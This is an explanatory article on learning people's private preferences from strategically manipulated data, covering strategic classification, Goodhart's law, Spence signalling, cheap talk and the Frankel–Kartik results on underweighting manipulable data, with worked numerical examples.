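# Learning private preferences from strategically manipulated data

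## The learning problem when agents know they are being learned from

Learning private preferences from strategically manipulated data means inferring something hidden about people, such as what they like or would pay, from data they produce and can change. The problem arises because people often know that someone is drawing conclusions from their data, and they have a stake in those conclusions. Economists have studied it since the 1970s in work on signalling and pricing. Computer scientists took it up later, mostly under the name "strategic classification".

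School admissions are a standard example. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so in principle a school could use it to choose students. But *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) points out that books are cheap, and parents who knew the rule could fill an attic with books nobody reads. Once admission depends on the number of books, the correlation becomes less reliable, because a large number may reflect either a studious family or one that simply knew the rule.

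The *learner* is the party that draws the inference and acts on it, such as a school, a seller, a platform, or a lender that scores borrowers from the records on their phones. The *agent* is the party who knows that the learner is using their data.

### The basic model

Each agent has a *type*, the private fact that the learner wants to infer, such as a taste, a value for some good or a level of skill. The learner cannot see an agent's type, but it knows roughly how common each type is. This starting estimate is its *prior*. The agent knows its own type and chooses what data to show, such as a purchase, a click, a completed form or a whole dataset. Economists call this choice a *signal*. The learner sees the signal and then takes an action, such as setting a price or granting a loan, and the agent cares which action it takes.

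Changing the data usually costs the agent something. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, Podimata's survey of the field, defines the agent's payoff as the value of the learner's decision minus the cost of moving from the true data to the data shown. An agent *best responds* when it picks the data that maximize this payoff. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, acceptance is worth +1 to the agent and rejection −1, so an agent who would otherwise be rejected alters its data only if it can secure acceptance at a cost of less than 2.

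*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) defines two more terms. The *natural action* is what an agent would do if nothing depended on the data, and *gaming ability* is how far the agent moves away from that action for a given reward. In the paper's search-engine example, a website's natural action reflects how relevant the site is to a query, and its gaming ability reflects how easily or willingly its owners alter the site to raise its ranking.

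Some models have no cost of manipulation. In *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026), a user sends the learner a report about a private dataset. The report is free to send and the learner cannot check it, so the user is restrained only by how they expect the learner to interpret it.

Agents can also respond to a rule by changing what it is meant to measure. A student who studies harder to get over an admission threshold becomes a better student, while one who switches schools to raise a class ranking changes only the ranking. Podimata calls the first case improvement and the second gaming. Most of the theory of inference from manipulated data concerns gaming, where the data change but the agent's type does not.

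### Naive inference and its critics

*Naive inference* treats data as if agents did not know or care that anyone was learning from them. Frankel and Kartik describe a naive designer who collects data before any rule is in force, estimates how the data relate to type, and then gives each agent the allocation that suits their estimated type. The estimate may be sound for that data, but it goes wrong once the rule is in force, because agents who want a higher allocation now have a reason to raise whatever the rule measures.

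Social scientists noticed the difficulty long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it was forecasting. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Goodhart's law* is better known in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Robert Lucas gave a reason in 1976, in what is now called the *Lucas critique*. People respond to the policy they face, so a new policy changes the relationships that an economist estimated under the old one. Lucas had in mind the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which a government could not exploit for long because firms and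 workers would come to expect the higher inflation. Goodhart has since returned to the subject in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which studies prediction models that are trained on unmanipulated data and then applied to agents who alter their data at a cost.

### Bayes' rule with a strategic agent

A learner that expects manipulation can still use Bayes' rule, the ordinary formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It has to apply the rule to what agents do when they know about the learner. Write π(θ) for the prior probability of type θ, and σ(m | θ) for the probability that an agent of type θ sends signal m. After seeing m, the learner's probability for type θ is

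P(θ | m) = σ(m | θ) π(θ) / Σ σ(m | θ′) π(θ′),

where the sum runs over all types θ′. A naive learner uses the same formula and puts the agents' natural behaviour in the place of σ. A sophisticated one puts in their strategy.

Take a shop whose buyers fall into two equal groups, one with a high value for the good and one with a low value. Low-value buyers always send a "low" signal, perhaps by browsing only the sale pages. High-value buyers pose as low-value ones with probability q, and otherwise send a "high" signal. Among 200 buyers, 100 then send "low" honestly and 100q send it as a pose. The chance that a buyer who signals "low" in fact has a high value is

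100q / (100 + 100q) = q / (1 + q).

If nobody poses (q = 0), this chance is 0 and the naive reading is right. With q = 1/2, there are 50 posers among 150 "low" signals, so the chance is 1/3. With q = 1, it is 1/2, the same as the prior, so the signal carries no information. Early posing has the largest effect, since raising q from 0 to 1/2 increases the chance by 1/3, while raising it from 1/2 to 1 adds only 1/6. A "high" signal remains conclusive whenever a buyer sends it, because low-value buyers never do.

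An *equilibrium* is a situation in which each side best responds to the other. In a *separating* equilibrium, different types send different signals, as at q = 0, and the learner finds out the type. In a *pooling* equilibrium, all types send the same signal, as at q = 1, and the learner is left with its prior. Between these extremes, the signal shifts the odds but leaves the type uncertain. Under full pooling, a learner that applies Bayes' rule has a correct estimate of 1/2, but the signal adds no information, and no cleverer reading of it would help.

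When agents can send any report without penalty, a pooling equilibrium always exists. If every agent sends the same report regardless of type, the learner has no reason to act on it, and if the learner ignores reports, no agent gains by sending a different one. Aryal and colleagues show, for a simple case, when another equilibrium exists in which reports carry information. Let the type be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The learner wants to choose a number equal to the type, while the agent wants that number to be higher by a fixed amount b. Every agent would exaggerate an exact report, but an equilibrium can exist with a coarse report, "below t" or "above t". The learner responds to "below" with the average of the lower range, t/2, and to "above" with the average of the upper range, (1 + t)/2. The cutoff holds if an agent exactly at t is indifferent between these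 two responses, so its preferred choice, t + b, must lie halfway between them. This gives t = 1/2 − 2b. For b = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.3, and at b = 1/4 it reaches zero, so the report no longer carries information.

Aryal and colleagues also show that when the type has several dimensions and the prior is symmetric in all directions around its mean, an informative equilibrium exists however large the conflict. The agent can report credibly on any direction at right angles to the disagreement, because it gains nothing by lying there.

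### Why agents change their data

Agents have at least four motives, and the motive affects which way the data bend.

The most familiar motive is to get a better decision now, which shifts the data towards whatever earns one. The parents with the attic, for example, want a place at the school. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a case in which officials added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census, and people then under-reported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, in order to look poorer.

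An agent may instead want better terms later, and is then often better off giving something up today. *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition* (Fudenberg and Villas-Boas, 2005) surveys markets in which sellers recognise past customers and set prices accordingly. A purchase reveals that the buyer values the good, so the seller raises the next price, and some buyers who expect this delay their purchase. Economists call the penalty for revealing such information the *ratchet effect*. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* analyses a related tactic, in which a buyer rejects offers to make the supplier believe that demand is very sensitive to price.

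People may hide their preferences for the sake of privacy, even when no price or decision depends on what an observer learns. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (Cummings, Echenique and Wierman, 2014) gives the example of Alice, who likes one political blog best but reads another because she knows she is being watched and does not want her views inferred from her reading. An observer who assumes she reads the blog she likes best will get her ranking of the two wrong.

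Agents may also change their behaviour because they want to be understood. Here, unlike with other motives, agent and learner want much the same thing. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas et al., 2024) gives the example of a listener who skips a "guilty pleasure" song they like because they fear getting too many similar songs. Nearly half the participants in the paper's study reported adapting their behaviour on the platforms they use in daily life. These people are trying to help the algorithm learn their tastes, but a platform that treats each click as a direct rating of the song will still infer the wrong preferences.

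### Who moves first

How much manipulation a learner faces depends on the order of play. Theorists work mainly with three timings, and the example of a buyer who poses as low-value shows why the choice matters. Suppose a high-value buyer would pay up to 10 and a low-value buyer up to 4, and that posing costs a high-value buyer 3 in time and trouble. The seller charges 10 after a "high" signal and must decide what to charge after a "low" one.

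A naive seller always charges 4 after a "low" signal. Every high-value buyer then poses as a low-value buyer, because posing costs 3 and saves 6, so the seller collects 4 from everyone.

Now suppose both sides choose at once, each best responding to the other. If every high-value buyer posed, half of the "low" signals would come from high-value buyers and the seller would do better charging 10, which would make posing pointless. If nobody posed, the seller would charge 4 after a "low" signal, and posing would be worthwhile again. In equilibrium, two-thirds of high-value buyers pose, and the seller charges 4 after a "low" signal half the time and 10 the other half. A "low" signal then comes from a high-value buyer with probability 2/5, so the seller earns 4 on average from either price. A poser expects to save 3, which equals the cost of posing. This is a *fixed point*, meaning that the seller's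 rule is a best response to the data it produces. Revenue is 5 per buyer.

The remaining possibility in a single encounter is that the learner *commits* to a rule, announcing it before agents choose their data and keeping to it whatever the data later show. This is called a Stackelberg game, after the model of a market leader and its follower, and it is the standard set-up in strategic classification. Suppose the seller announces that it will charge 4 slightly less than half the time after "low", and 10 in all other cases. Posing now costs a buyer more than it saves, so nobody poses, and revenue rises to nearly 6.

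| Seller | High-value buyers who pose | Revenue per buyer | Buyers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | all | 4 | 1.5 |
| Fixed point | two-thirds | 5 | 0 |
| Committed | none | almost 6 | 0 |

The committed seller knows that every "low" signal now comes from a low-value buyer, but more than half the time it still asks for 10 and loses the sale. A seller free to reconsider would drop the price to 4. Buyers who expected that would start posing as low-value buyers again, and the gain from committing would disappear. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw the same contrast for prediction models in general. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, and *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better once people had reacted to it. The optimal model never does worse than the stable one, and it can do better.

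Frankel and Kartik give two reasons why real learners may still end up at a fixed point. The first is that a large platform keeps updating its rule as behaviour shifts, until the updates stop changing anything. The second is competition. If one bank among many deliberately made less than full use of credit data, it would lose out to its rivals, so the market as a whole ends up at the fixed point even though no single bank chose it.

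In the third timing, the learner deals with the same agent repeatedly, so what the agent does today can later count as evidence for or against it. Cen and colleagues distinguish a naive user, who picks the most enjoyable behaviour at each step, from a strategic user, who picks a plan that maximises total enjoyment over all the steps, counting the effect of each action on later recommendations. With only one step, both users behave the same way. Commitment matters here too. Fudenberg and Villas-Boas note that a seller may gain by binding itself to ignore what it learns about its customers.

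Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that how fast each side adapts determines which one leads and which follows. A learner that revises its rule slowly leads, because agents have time to settle on a response. If it revises faster than agents can adjust, it follows them, and in some standard settings both sides do better that way.

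### What counts as success

A learner that wants *accuracy* tries to make decisions that match the truth about agents. Hardt and colleagues measure this as the probability that the decision on the altered data agrees with the correct label for the original data. This measure ignores the burden on agents of changing their data. A seller wants *revenue*, so correct beliefs about buyers matter only insofar as they lead to better prices.

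*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) measures one part of the agents' *welfare*, the *social burden*, which is the average cost to qualified people of being accepted. If a school raises its threshold to a hundred books to exclude families who bought fifty for show, studious families must buy more books too. The paper finds a general trade-off between the institution's accuracy and the burden on the people it judges.

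The three standards can rank the same outcomes differently. In the shop, the committed seller has the most accurate picture of its buyers and the highest revenue, while buyers as a group do best under the naive seller. If the seller's and buyers' gains count equally, the fixed point is the worst of the three, with a total gain of 5, compared with 5.5 under the naive seller and almost 6 under the committed one.

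## When the learner can see through the manipulation

Manipulation destroys information when it makes different types produce the same data, as posing did in the shop. If agents alter their data but different types still produce different data, a learner that knows how agents behave can infer each agent's type from the altered data.

### When everyone shifts by the same amount

Suppose every applicant to a school takes a coaching course that adds 50 points to a test score and has no other effect. A school that knows this subtracts 50 from each score and recovers the originals. The applicants gain nothing from the course, but anyone who skipped it would end up with a score 50 points too low, because the school would still make the subtraction.

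Agents with the same incentives shift their actions by the same amount. In a simple version of the model by Frankel and Kartik, an agent with natural action η and gaming ability γ loses (x − η)²/(2γ) by showing x. If the learner's estimate rises one for one with x, the agent raises x until the loss from the last unit equals the gain, at x = η + γ. If every agent has γ = 3, each overstates by 3 and loses 1.5 by doing so, and the learner subtracts 3 to recover η.

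The same shift can mislead an audience if only some people correct for it. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, consider a stock analyst who knows what a share is worth and wants investors' average estimate to be too high by an amount b. A fraction q of investors believe whatever the analyst reports, and the rest correct for the exaggeration. In equilibrium the analyst overstates the value by b/q. If b = 1 and q = 1/4, the analyst adds 4. The believers then overestimate by 4, the others subtract 4 and get the value right, and the average estimate is too high by 1, as the analyst wanted. A larger exaggeration would push the average above that target.

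When fewer investors take reports literally, each of those who do is misled more. If only one investor in ten does, the analyst inflates the report by 10. Kartik and colleagues see this as a reason for regulators to force financial firms to separate research from investment banking. A firm that profits from investors who take reports literally may not separate the two voluntarily, and the separation leaves the other investors no worse off.

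### Signals that cost higher types less

Agents may shift their data by different amounts. In the main example of Spence (1973), *Job Market Signaling*, the learner is an employer who can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive they will be, and education does not increase productivity. Much of signalling theory grew out of this example.

Applicants have productivity 1 or 2. Counting both money and effort, y units of education cost a less productive applicant y and a more productive one y/2. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and a wage of 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant would net only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by getting 1.5 units, so they take the wage of 1 instead. A more productive applicant nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so they get the education. The employer's rule therefore separates the two groups perfectly.

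This works because education is less of a burden for productive people. If it were the same burden for everyone, both groups would make the same choice. The general requirement is the *single-crossing condition*, under which any increase in the signal is less of a burden for a higher type than for a lower one. The name comes from a graph with one curve for each of two types, running through the combinations of signal and reward that the type finds equally good. The two curves cross only once.

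To separate the groups, a signal must satisfy single crossing and also come in suitable amounts. Spence points out that if people could get education only in blocks of one or three units, no pass mark would separate the groups. One unit is too little to deter the less productive applicants, and three units would cost the more productive ones more than they would gain from the higher wage.

The same logic applies when the type θ can be any real number from 0 upwards. An agent who chooses a signal x has utility equal to the learner's estimate of θ minus x²/(2θ). With the learner's estimate held fixed, a small increase in x lowers utility by x/θ per unit. This loss falls as θ rises, so single crossing holds.

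Write e(x) for the learner's estimate after seeing x. The agent raises x until the gain from a little more equals the cost:

e′(x) = x/θ.

In a separating equilibrium the estimate is correct, so θ = e(x). Substituting this gives e(x)·e′(x) = x, and therefore e(x)² = x² + c for some constant c. The lowest type, θ = 0, cannot gain by signalling because the learner will identify it anyway, so it chooses x = 0. Hence c = 0 and e(x) = x. Every agent therefore chooses x = θ, and the learner can read θ directly from the signal.

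An agent of type 4, for example, chooses x = 4 and gets 4 − 16/8 = 2. Choosing 3 or 5 would give it 1.875.

If nothing depended on x, every agent would choose 0, so data collected before the learner announced any interest would contain no information about type. In this example, the learner can tell agents apart only because they manipulate x.

### The waste ratio

The agents pay heavily for this accuracy. An agent of type θ receives θ and spends θ²/(2θ) = θ/2, which is half the reward.

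Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, call the share of the reward that signalling uses up the *waste ratio*, and derive a formula for it. Let B be the percentage by which the reward rises when the learner's estimate of the type rises by 1%. Let S be the percentage by which the cost of a given signal falls when the true type rises by 1%. If both are constant, the waste ratio is the same for every type:

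waste ratio = B/(B + S).

In the worked example, the reward is proportional to the estimate and the cost is proportional to 1/θ, so B = S = 1 and the ratio is one half. If the reward were proportional to the square of the estimate, B would be 2 and agents would lose two-thirds of the reward to manipulation costs. If B stayed at 1 and the cost were proportional to 1/θ³, S would be 3 and they would lose a quarter.

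The proof follows the same steps as the example. The reward is θ^B and the cost is D(x)·θ^(−S), where D(x) measures how hard the signal x is to produce. For each type to choose its own signal, D must rise with the type at the rate Bθ^(B−1)·θ^S. Integrating from type 0 gives D = B/(B + S)·θ^(B+S). Multiplying by θ^(−S) gives the agent's cost, B/(B + S)·θ^B, which is the stated share of the reward.

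The answer does not depend on the difficulty function D, so a harder test does not reduce wasteful spending. Doubling the cost in the worked example to x²/θ reduces the signal from θ to about 0.71θ, but each agent still spends θ/2 because the smaller signal now costs as much as the larger one did. Raising the stakes also leaves the ratio of spending to reward unchanged, since doubling the reward doubles the spending.

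More competition increases the waste. When N candidates with uniformly distributed types compete for a single prize and S = 1, they waste (N − 1)/N of the value of what they stand to win. That is half the value with two candidates and 90% with ten.

Whether the information is worth this much depends on its use. In the worked example, a learner that knew nothing would give every agent the average type as a reward. The total paid out would be the same and nobody would spend anything on signals, so agents as a group lose by separating. Frankel and Kartik compare this kind of pooling with separation in a labour market where firms invest more in workers they believe to be able, so knowing a worker's type raises output. With B = S = 2, separation produces a larger total than pooling, net of spending on signals, if the standard deviation of types exceeds their mean, and a smaller one if it is below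 the mean.

Frankel and Kartik note in their earlier paper on manipulable data that when single crossing produces full separation, the fixed-point rule already matches every agent to the right decision. A learner that cares only about accuracy therefore cannot improve on that rule, even with commitment, which made signals more accurate in the shop.

### Lies that the learner can decode

Many signals are claims with a literal meaning, such as a reported profit or a reference for a student. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies agents who can make false claims but have some disincentive to do so, such as the risk of a penalty, the time it takes to falsify accounts, or a dislike of lying. Single crossing holds here because a high claim is less of a lie for a high type than for a low type.

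In Kartik's main example, an agent of type t wants the learner's estimate to be t + b and loses the square of the estimate's distance from that target. The agent loses a further k(m − t)² by claiming m, where k scales the loss from lying. Honesty cannot be an equilibrium, because if the learner believed every claim, an agent could improve the estimate with a very small exaggeration and lose almost nothing by lying. Once the learner expects exaggeration and discounts for it, the learner underestimates an honest agent, so everyone has to exaggerate just to be estimated correctly.

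Where types separate, the claim m(t) satisfies

m′(t) = b / (k(m(t) − t)).

This is the point at which the gain from appearing slightly better equals the added penalty for a slightly larger lie. In the equilibrium of this kind with the smallest penalties, the lowest type tells the truth, and the exaggeration grows with the type towards b/k. With b = 0.1 and k = 1, most types overstate by nearly 0.1. The learner knows the function m, so it inverts m to recover t from the claim. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes lying from deception for cases like this one, where the lies deceive no one.

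Kartik and colleagues prove that if types and claims have no upper limit, a fully separating equilibrium, in which each type makes a different claim, exists for any positive cost of lying. People exaggerate more when this cost is lower, but the learner can still infer their true types.

Most real scales do have a top, such as an A or ten out of ten, and there separation breaks down. Each type must claim more than the truth to distinguish itself from the types below, and agents near the top run out of higher claims to make. When types and claims both run from 0 to 1, the separating claim reaches 1 at the type

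1 − (b/k)(1 − e^(−k/b)),

which is always below 1. For b = 0.1 and k = 1 it is about 0.9. Pooling in fact begins a little lower, because an agent just under that point does better by jumping to the top claim and being taken for an average member of the group there. Solving Kartik's condition for the agent who is indifferent puts the cutoff at about 0.86. Everyone below it can be identified exactly. Everyone above it claims to be a 1, and the learner estimates them all at 0.93.

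A higher penalty for lying shrinks this top group and brings claims closer to the truth. If the penalty falls, pooling spreads down the scale until hardly any type separates.

### Free messages

When lying carries no penalty, economists call the messages *cheap talk*. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that in equilibrium the agent in effect divides the range of types into intervals and reports only which interval the true type falls in. The two-report example in the basic model, with its cutoff at 1/2 − 2b, is a special case of this result. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

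The number of intervals the learner can tell apart depends on the bias b. Assume that types are uniform and the bias is fixed, as in the two-report example, and that each side's loss is the squared distance from the number it wants. The condition that determined the single cutoff in that example now applies at every boundary, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it.

If the lowest interval has length a, the lengths of N intervals add up to Na + 2N(N − 1)b, and this sum must equal 1. Since a has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

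2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For b = 1/20, three intervals satisfy this condition (0.6), but four do not (1.2). Two intervals require b < 1/4, the same limit as in the two-report example. The following equilibria exist when b = 1/20.

| Intervals | Cutoffs | Learner's estimates | Reduction in expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.50 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.70 | 72% |
| 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 81% |

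The intervals widen towards the top because agents want to be overrated, which makes high claims the least believable. In the three-interval equilibrium, the lowest report narrows the type down to a range of 0.13, while the highest leaves a range of 0.53.

Before learning their types, agents also prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. The learner's estimates are right on average in every equilibrium, so agents do not systematically gain from their bias, and vague reports only add to the error.

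A modest lying cost can restore some information when free reports convey none. In the same example, Kartik finds that reports become completely uninformative only when the bias b reaches k + 1/4, where k measures the lying cost. At b = 0.3, a lying cost of k = 0.1 is therefore enough to make otherwise useless reports partly informative.

### What the learner has to know

In each of these cases, the learner has to know what manipulation costs. In the worked example with signal x = θ, suppose that signalling really costs x²/θ, twice what the learner believes. Each agent will then choose x = θ/2, and a learner that still takes x at face value will underrate everyone by half. It will still rank them correctly, which may be enough for a school with a fixed number of places but not for a seller setting a price.

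The type must also be the only thing about an agent that is hidden from the learner. An agent of type 2 who can signal at half the usual cost chooses the same x as an ordinary agent of type 4, so no formula based on x can tell them apart.

The learner's beliefs about behaviour have to be right as well. Spence explains how an employer might arrive at correct beliefs by hiring people, finding out how productive they are, and revising its view of what education indicates. The employer then adjusts its wages, and the next applicants respond to the new wages. This process depends on the learner eventually seeing the truth. An employer usually does, and a lender sees who repays, but a seller who loses a customer may never find out what that customer would have paid.

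### Many equilibria

A learner that knows the costs correctly may still not know how to interpret a signal, because the same costs can support many equilibria. In Spence's example, any pass mark between 1 and 2 separates the two groups. A higher mark within that range sorts them no better and only makes productive applicants spend more on education. In other equilibria, education carries no information about productivity. If the groups are equal in size and the employer demands 0.4 units of education for a wage of 1.5, everyone complies and the requirement persists.

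Spence uses this to show how an employer could treat two groups differently even if their abilities and costs are identical. The employer might require 1.1 units of education from men and 1.9 from women, so an applicant with 1.5 units would get the high wage if male and the low one if female. Both rules identify productive applicants perfectly, so the employer never sees evidence against either. But after education costs, productive women are left with 1.05 and productive men with 1.45.

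One reply is that some equilibria rest on implausible beliefs about signals that nobody sends. Suppose the pass mark is 1.5 and an applicant has 1.2 units. A less productive applicant could not gain from this even by earning the high wage, since 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, which is less than the 1 available without education. The employer should therefore conclude that the applicant is productive. In-Koo Cho and David Kreps formalized this reasoning in 1987 as the *intuitive criterion*. In the two-group example, it eliminates pooling and lowers the pass mark to 1, leaving only the separating equilibrium with the least education. This equilibrium need not be good for the applicants. With equal groups, productive applicants end up with 1.5, the same as if nobody signalled, and the others fall from 1.5 to 1.

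That test rules nothing out when messages have no direct effect on payoffs. Agents then lose nothing by using every available message, so there may be no unsent message to reason about. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) proposes a different test, "no incentive to separate", which rejects an equilibrium if the lowest type would rather prove its type than accept the estimate it gets there. With b = 1/20, type 0 wants an estimate of 0.05 and would get 0 by proving its type, a miss of 0.05. The one-interval and two-interval equilibria fail because they give it 0.5 and 0.2, which are both further off. The three-interval equilibrium gives it 0.07 and passes. Under a regularity condition that this example meets, only the equilibrium with the most intervals survives.

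Chen and colleagues defend the test by adding a small cost of lying, or a small chance that agents are honest and learners credulous, and then shrinking it to zero. Among equilibria where higher types make higher claims, only those that pass the test remain in the limit. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, instead reach a single equilibrium by repeatedly discarding strategies that are never better than some alternative. They also show that players who keep best responding to each other converge on the same outcome. Their argument requires both sides to use monotonic strategies, meaning that higher types never send lower messages and the learner never responds to a higher message with a lower estimate. Agent and learner must therefore already agree on which messages count as higher.

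## When agents differ in how easily they can manipulate

Decoding fails when agents differ in a second hidden trait, their gaming ability. Suppose one applicant to a school would score 75 on the entrance test without special preparation and can add 5 points by drilling old papers. Another would score 70 and can add 10, because her parents pay for a tutor. Both end up with 80. Even if the school knows that applicants gain 7.5 points on average, subtracting 7.5 from each score puts both at 72.5, too low for the first applicant and too high for the second.

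*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses signals whose high values may reflect either a high natural action or a high gaming ability. Single crossing fails because a weak applicant with a good tutor may reach a high score more easily than a strong applicant without one. When agents gain more from a high signal, or can raise it more easily, the signal reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action.

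A learner can make data more informative by letting less depend on it. If less depended on the test and the two applicants therefore prepared half as much, they would score 77.5 and 75, and the school could tell which was stronger.

### A linear model

How far should a learner go in this direction? In their paper on manipulable data, Frankel and Kartik answer the question with a model that needs little more than ordinary regression. The learner wants to give each agent an allocation y equal to the agent's natural action η, and its loss is the squared difference (y − η)². It sees only the data x and commits to a rule of the form

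y = βx + β₀.

The number β is the weight on the data. An agent with gaming ability γ responds by showing

x = η + mβγ,

where m measures how easily agents in general can alter the data. The response follows from the same quadratic cost as when all agents shift equally, now divided by m: (x − η)²/(2mγ). The same formula applies if manipulation is equally costly for everyone but some agents want a high allocation more than others do. A seller with no scruples about fake reviews counts as having high gaming ability, even if anyone could buy the reviews at the same price.

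Now suppose the learner collects data while a rule with weight β is in force and runs a regression to predict η from x. If natural action and gaming ability are uncorrelated, with variances σ_η² and σ_γ², the slope of the regression line is

b(β) = σ_η² / (σ_η² + m²β²σ_γ²).

When the weight β is 0, nobody manipulates, so x equals η and the slope b(β) is 1. As β rises, differences in gaming ability add variation to x that is unrelated to η, and the slope falls. At a fixed point, the slope equals the weight, so b(β) = β.

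The learner's expected loss has two parts:

loss = σ_η²(1 − R²) + (β − b(β))² Var(x).

R² is the share of the variation in η that the data explain. The first part, the *information loss*, is the error that would remain even if the learner made the best linear use of the data. The second, the *misallocation loss*, is the extra error from using a weight other than the regression slope, and it is zero at a fixed point.

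### Four rules compared

Let m and both variances equal 1, and measure each trait as a difference from its average, so that both means are zero. This last step loses nothing, because the constant β₀ can absorb any averages. The learner's error y − η is then β²γ − (1 − β)η, and the expected loss is

loss = (1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term arises because a weight below 1 shrinks real differences between agents, and the second because differences in gaming ability affect the allocations. Raising β towards 1 reduces the first term and increases the second.

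| Rule | Weight β | Regression slope on the resulting data | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Naive | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Committed | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

The naive learner's weight of 1 comes from unmanipulated data. Once agents respond, the learner does no better than ignoring the data and assigning everyone the average.

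The fixed point solves β = 1/(1 + β²), which gives β ≈ 0.68 and removes about two-thirds of that loss. A learner that can commit does slightly better by choosing β ≈ 0.59, where the derivative of the loss is zero (2β³ + β = 1).

The committed learner deliberately underuses its data. A statistician who ran a regression on the data produced under the weight of 0.59 would recommend raising it to 0.74. If agents kept behaving as before, the switch would cut the loss from 0.29 to 0.26. But they would respond to the higher weight by manipulating more, and the loss would rise to 0.37.

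Agents also gain from the commitment. An agent spends mβ²γ/2 on manipulation, so lowering β from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces this spending by a quarter, while the average allocation stays the same.

### Why using the data less improves accuracy

If a learner at the fixed point lowers its weight by 0.01, agents manipulate less, and the information loss falls by about 0.0064. The weight is then slightly below the regression slope, which adds a misallocation loss of only 0.0004. Lowering the weight by 0.02 instead roughly doubles the reduction in information loss, to 0.0128, but roughly quadruples the misallocation loss, to 0.0015.

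The fixed point minimizes the misallocation loss, so reducing the weight slightly from there barely increases that loss. Economists call this a second-order loss. The information loss is not at its minimum there, so it falls in proportion to the reduction, which is a first-order gain. If the reduction is small enough, the gain therefore exceeds the loss.

The same reasoning explains why the learner should not ignore the data. At β = 0 the information loss is at its minimum but the misallocation loss is not, so putting a little weight on the data reduces the total loss. The total loss therefore has a local minimum somewhere between zero and the fixed point. In the worked example, simple calculus shows that there is only one. In general, the loss is a fourth-degree polynomial in β that can have several local minima, and most of Frankel and Kartik's proof goes into showing that the lowest always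 lies between zero and the smallest positive fixed point.

With zero correlation, the size of the adjustment depends only on k = mσ_γ/σ_η, which measures how susceptible the data are to manipulation. The fixed-point weight β solves k²β³ + β = 1, and the committed weight solves 2k²β³ + β = 1. The committed weight is therefore the fixed-point weight for a population whose gaming ability has twice the variance. When k is close to zero, both weights are close to 1 and commitment hardly matters. As k grows, both weights fall towards zero and the committed weight falls towards 79% of the fixed-point weight, so the learner in this model never has reason to cut the fixed-point weight by more than about a fifth.

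Bounded scales can justify the same flattening even when all agents have the same gaming ability. In a second model by Frankel and Kartik, the natural action is either 0 or 1, and an agent with a natural action of 0 can show 1 at a fixed cost. Suppose half the agents have each natural action and the cost is 0.3. A naive learner gives each agent the number it shows, so everyone shows 1 and the expected squared error is 0.5. At the fixed point, everyone still shows 1 but receives 0.5, which reduces the error to 0.25. A committed learner gives 0.35 to agents who show 0 and 0.65 to those who show 1. An agent with a natural action of 0 would then gain only 0.3 by showing 1, which equals the cost, so it has no reason to do so. Every allocation is off by 0.35, and the expected squared error is about 0.12.

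### More observers

*Muddled Information* also describes how showing agents' actions to more observers can make those actions less informative for the existing ones. Suppose banks use a credit score to set loan terms, and landlords then begin to check the same score. Borrowers now have more reason to improve their scores. Because they differ in how well they can do this, the score becomes a worse guide for the banks.

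In the linear model, if a second learner attaches the same rewards to the same data, an agent gains twice as much from each unit of x, which has the same effect as doubling m. In the worked example, the fixed point falls from 0.68 to 0.50. Each learner's loss rises from 0.32 to 0.50, and neither learner has an incentive to account for the harm it does to the other.

### Where the result changes

An agent's natural action and gaming ability may be correlated. Frankel and Kartik expect a positive correlation in school testing, because richer families can provide both better schooling and better test preparation. If the correlation is positive or zero, there is exactly one positive fixed point, and it is below 1.

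On a sales platform the correlation may be negative, since sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. Manipulation then narrows the visible gap between good and bad sellers, and the platform may need a weight above 1 to widen it again. With a correlation ρ, the regression slope becomes

b(β) = (1 + ρkβ) / (1 + k²β² + 2ρkβ).

For ρ = −0.8 and k = 0.2, the fixed point is about 1.20 and the committed weight is about 1.14. The committed learner still reacts less than it would at the fixed point, but more than a naive learner would.

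A strong negative correlation can also produce several fixed points. At ρ = −0.99 and k = 0.24 there are three, with weights of about 1.60, 2.86 and 3.79. The loss at the lowest weight is less than 1% of the loss from ignoring the data, compared with 8% at the middle weight and 62% at the highest. If repeated re-estimation settles at a fixed point, the loss therefore depends heavily on which one. The committed weight, about 1.52, is below all three.

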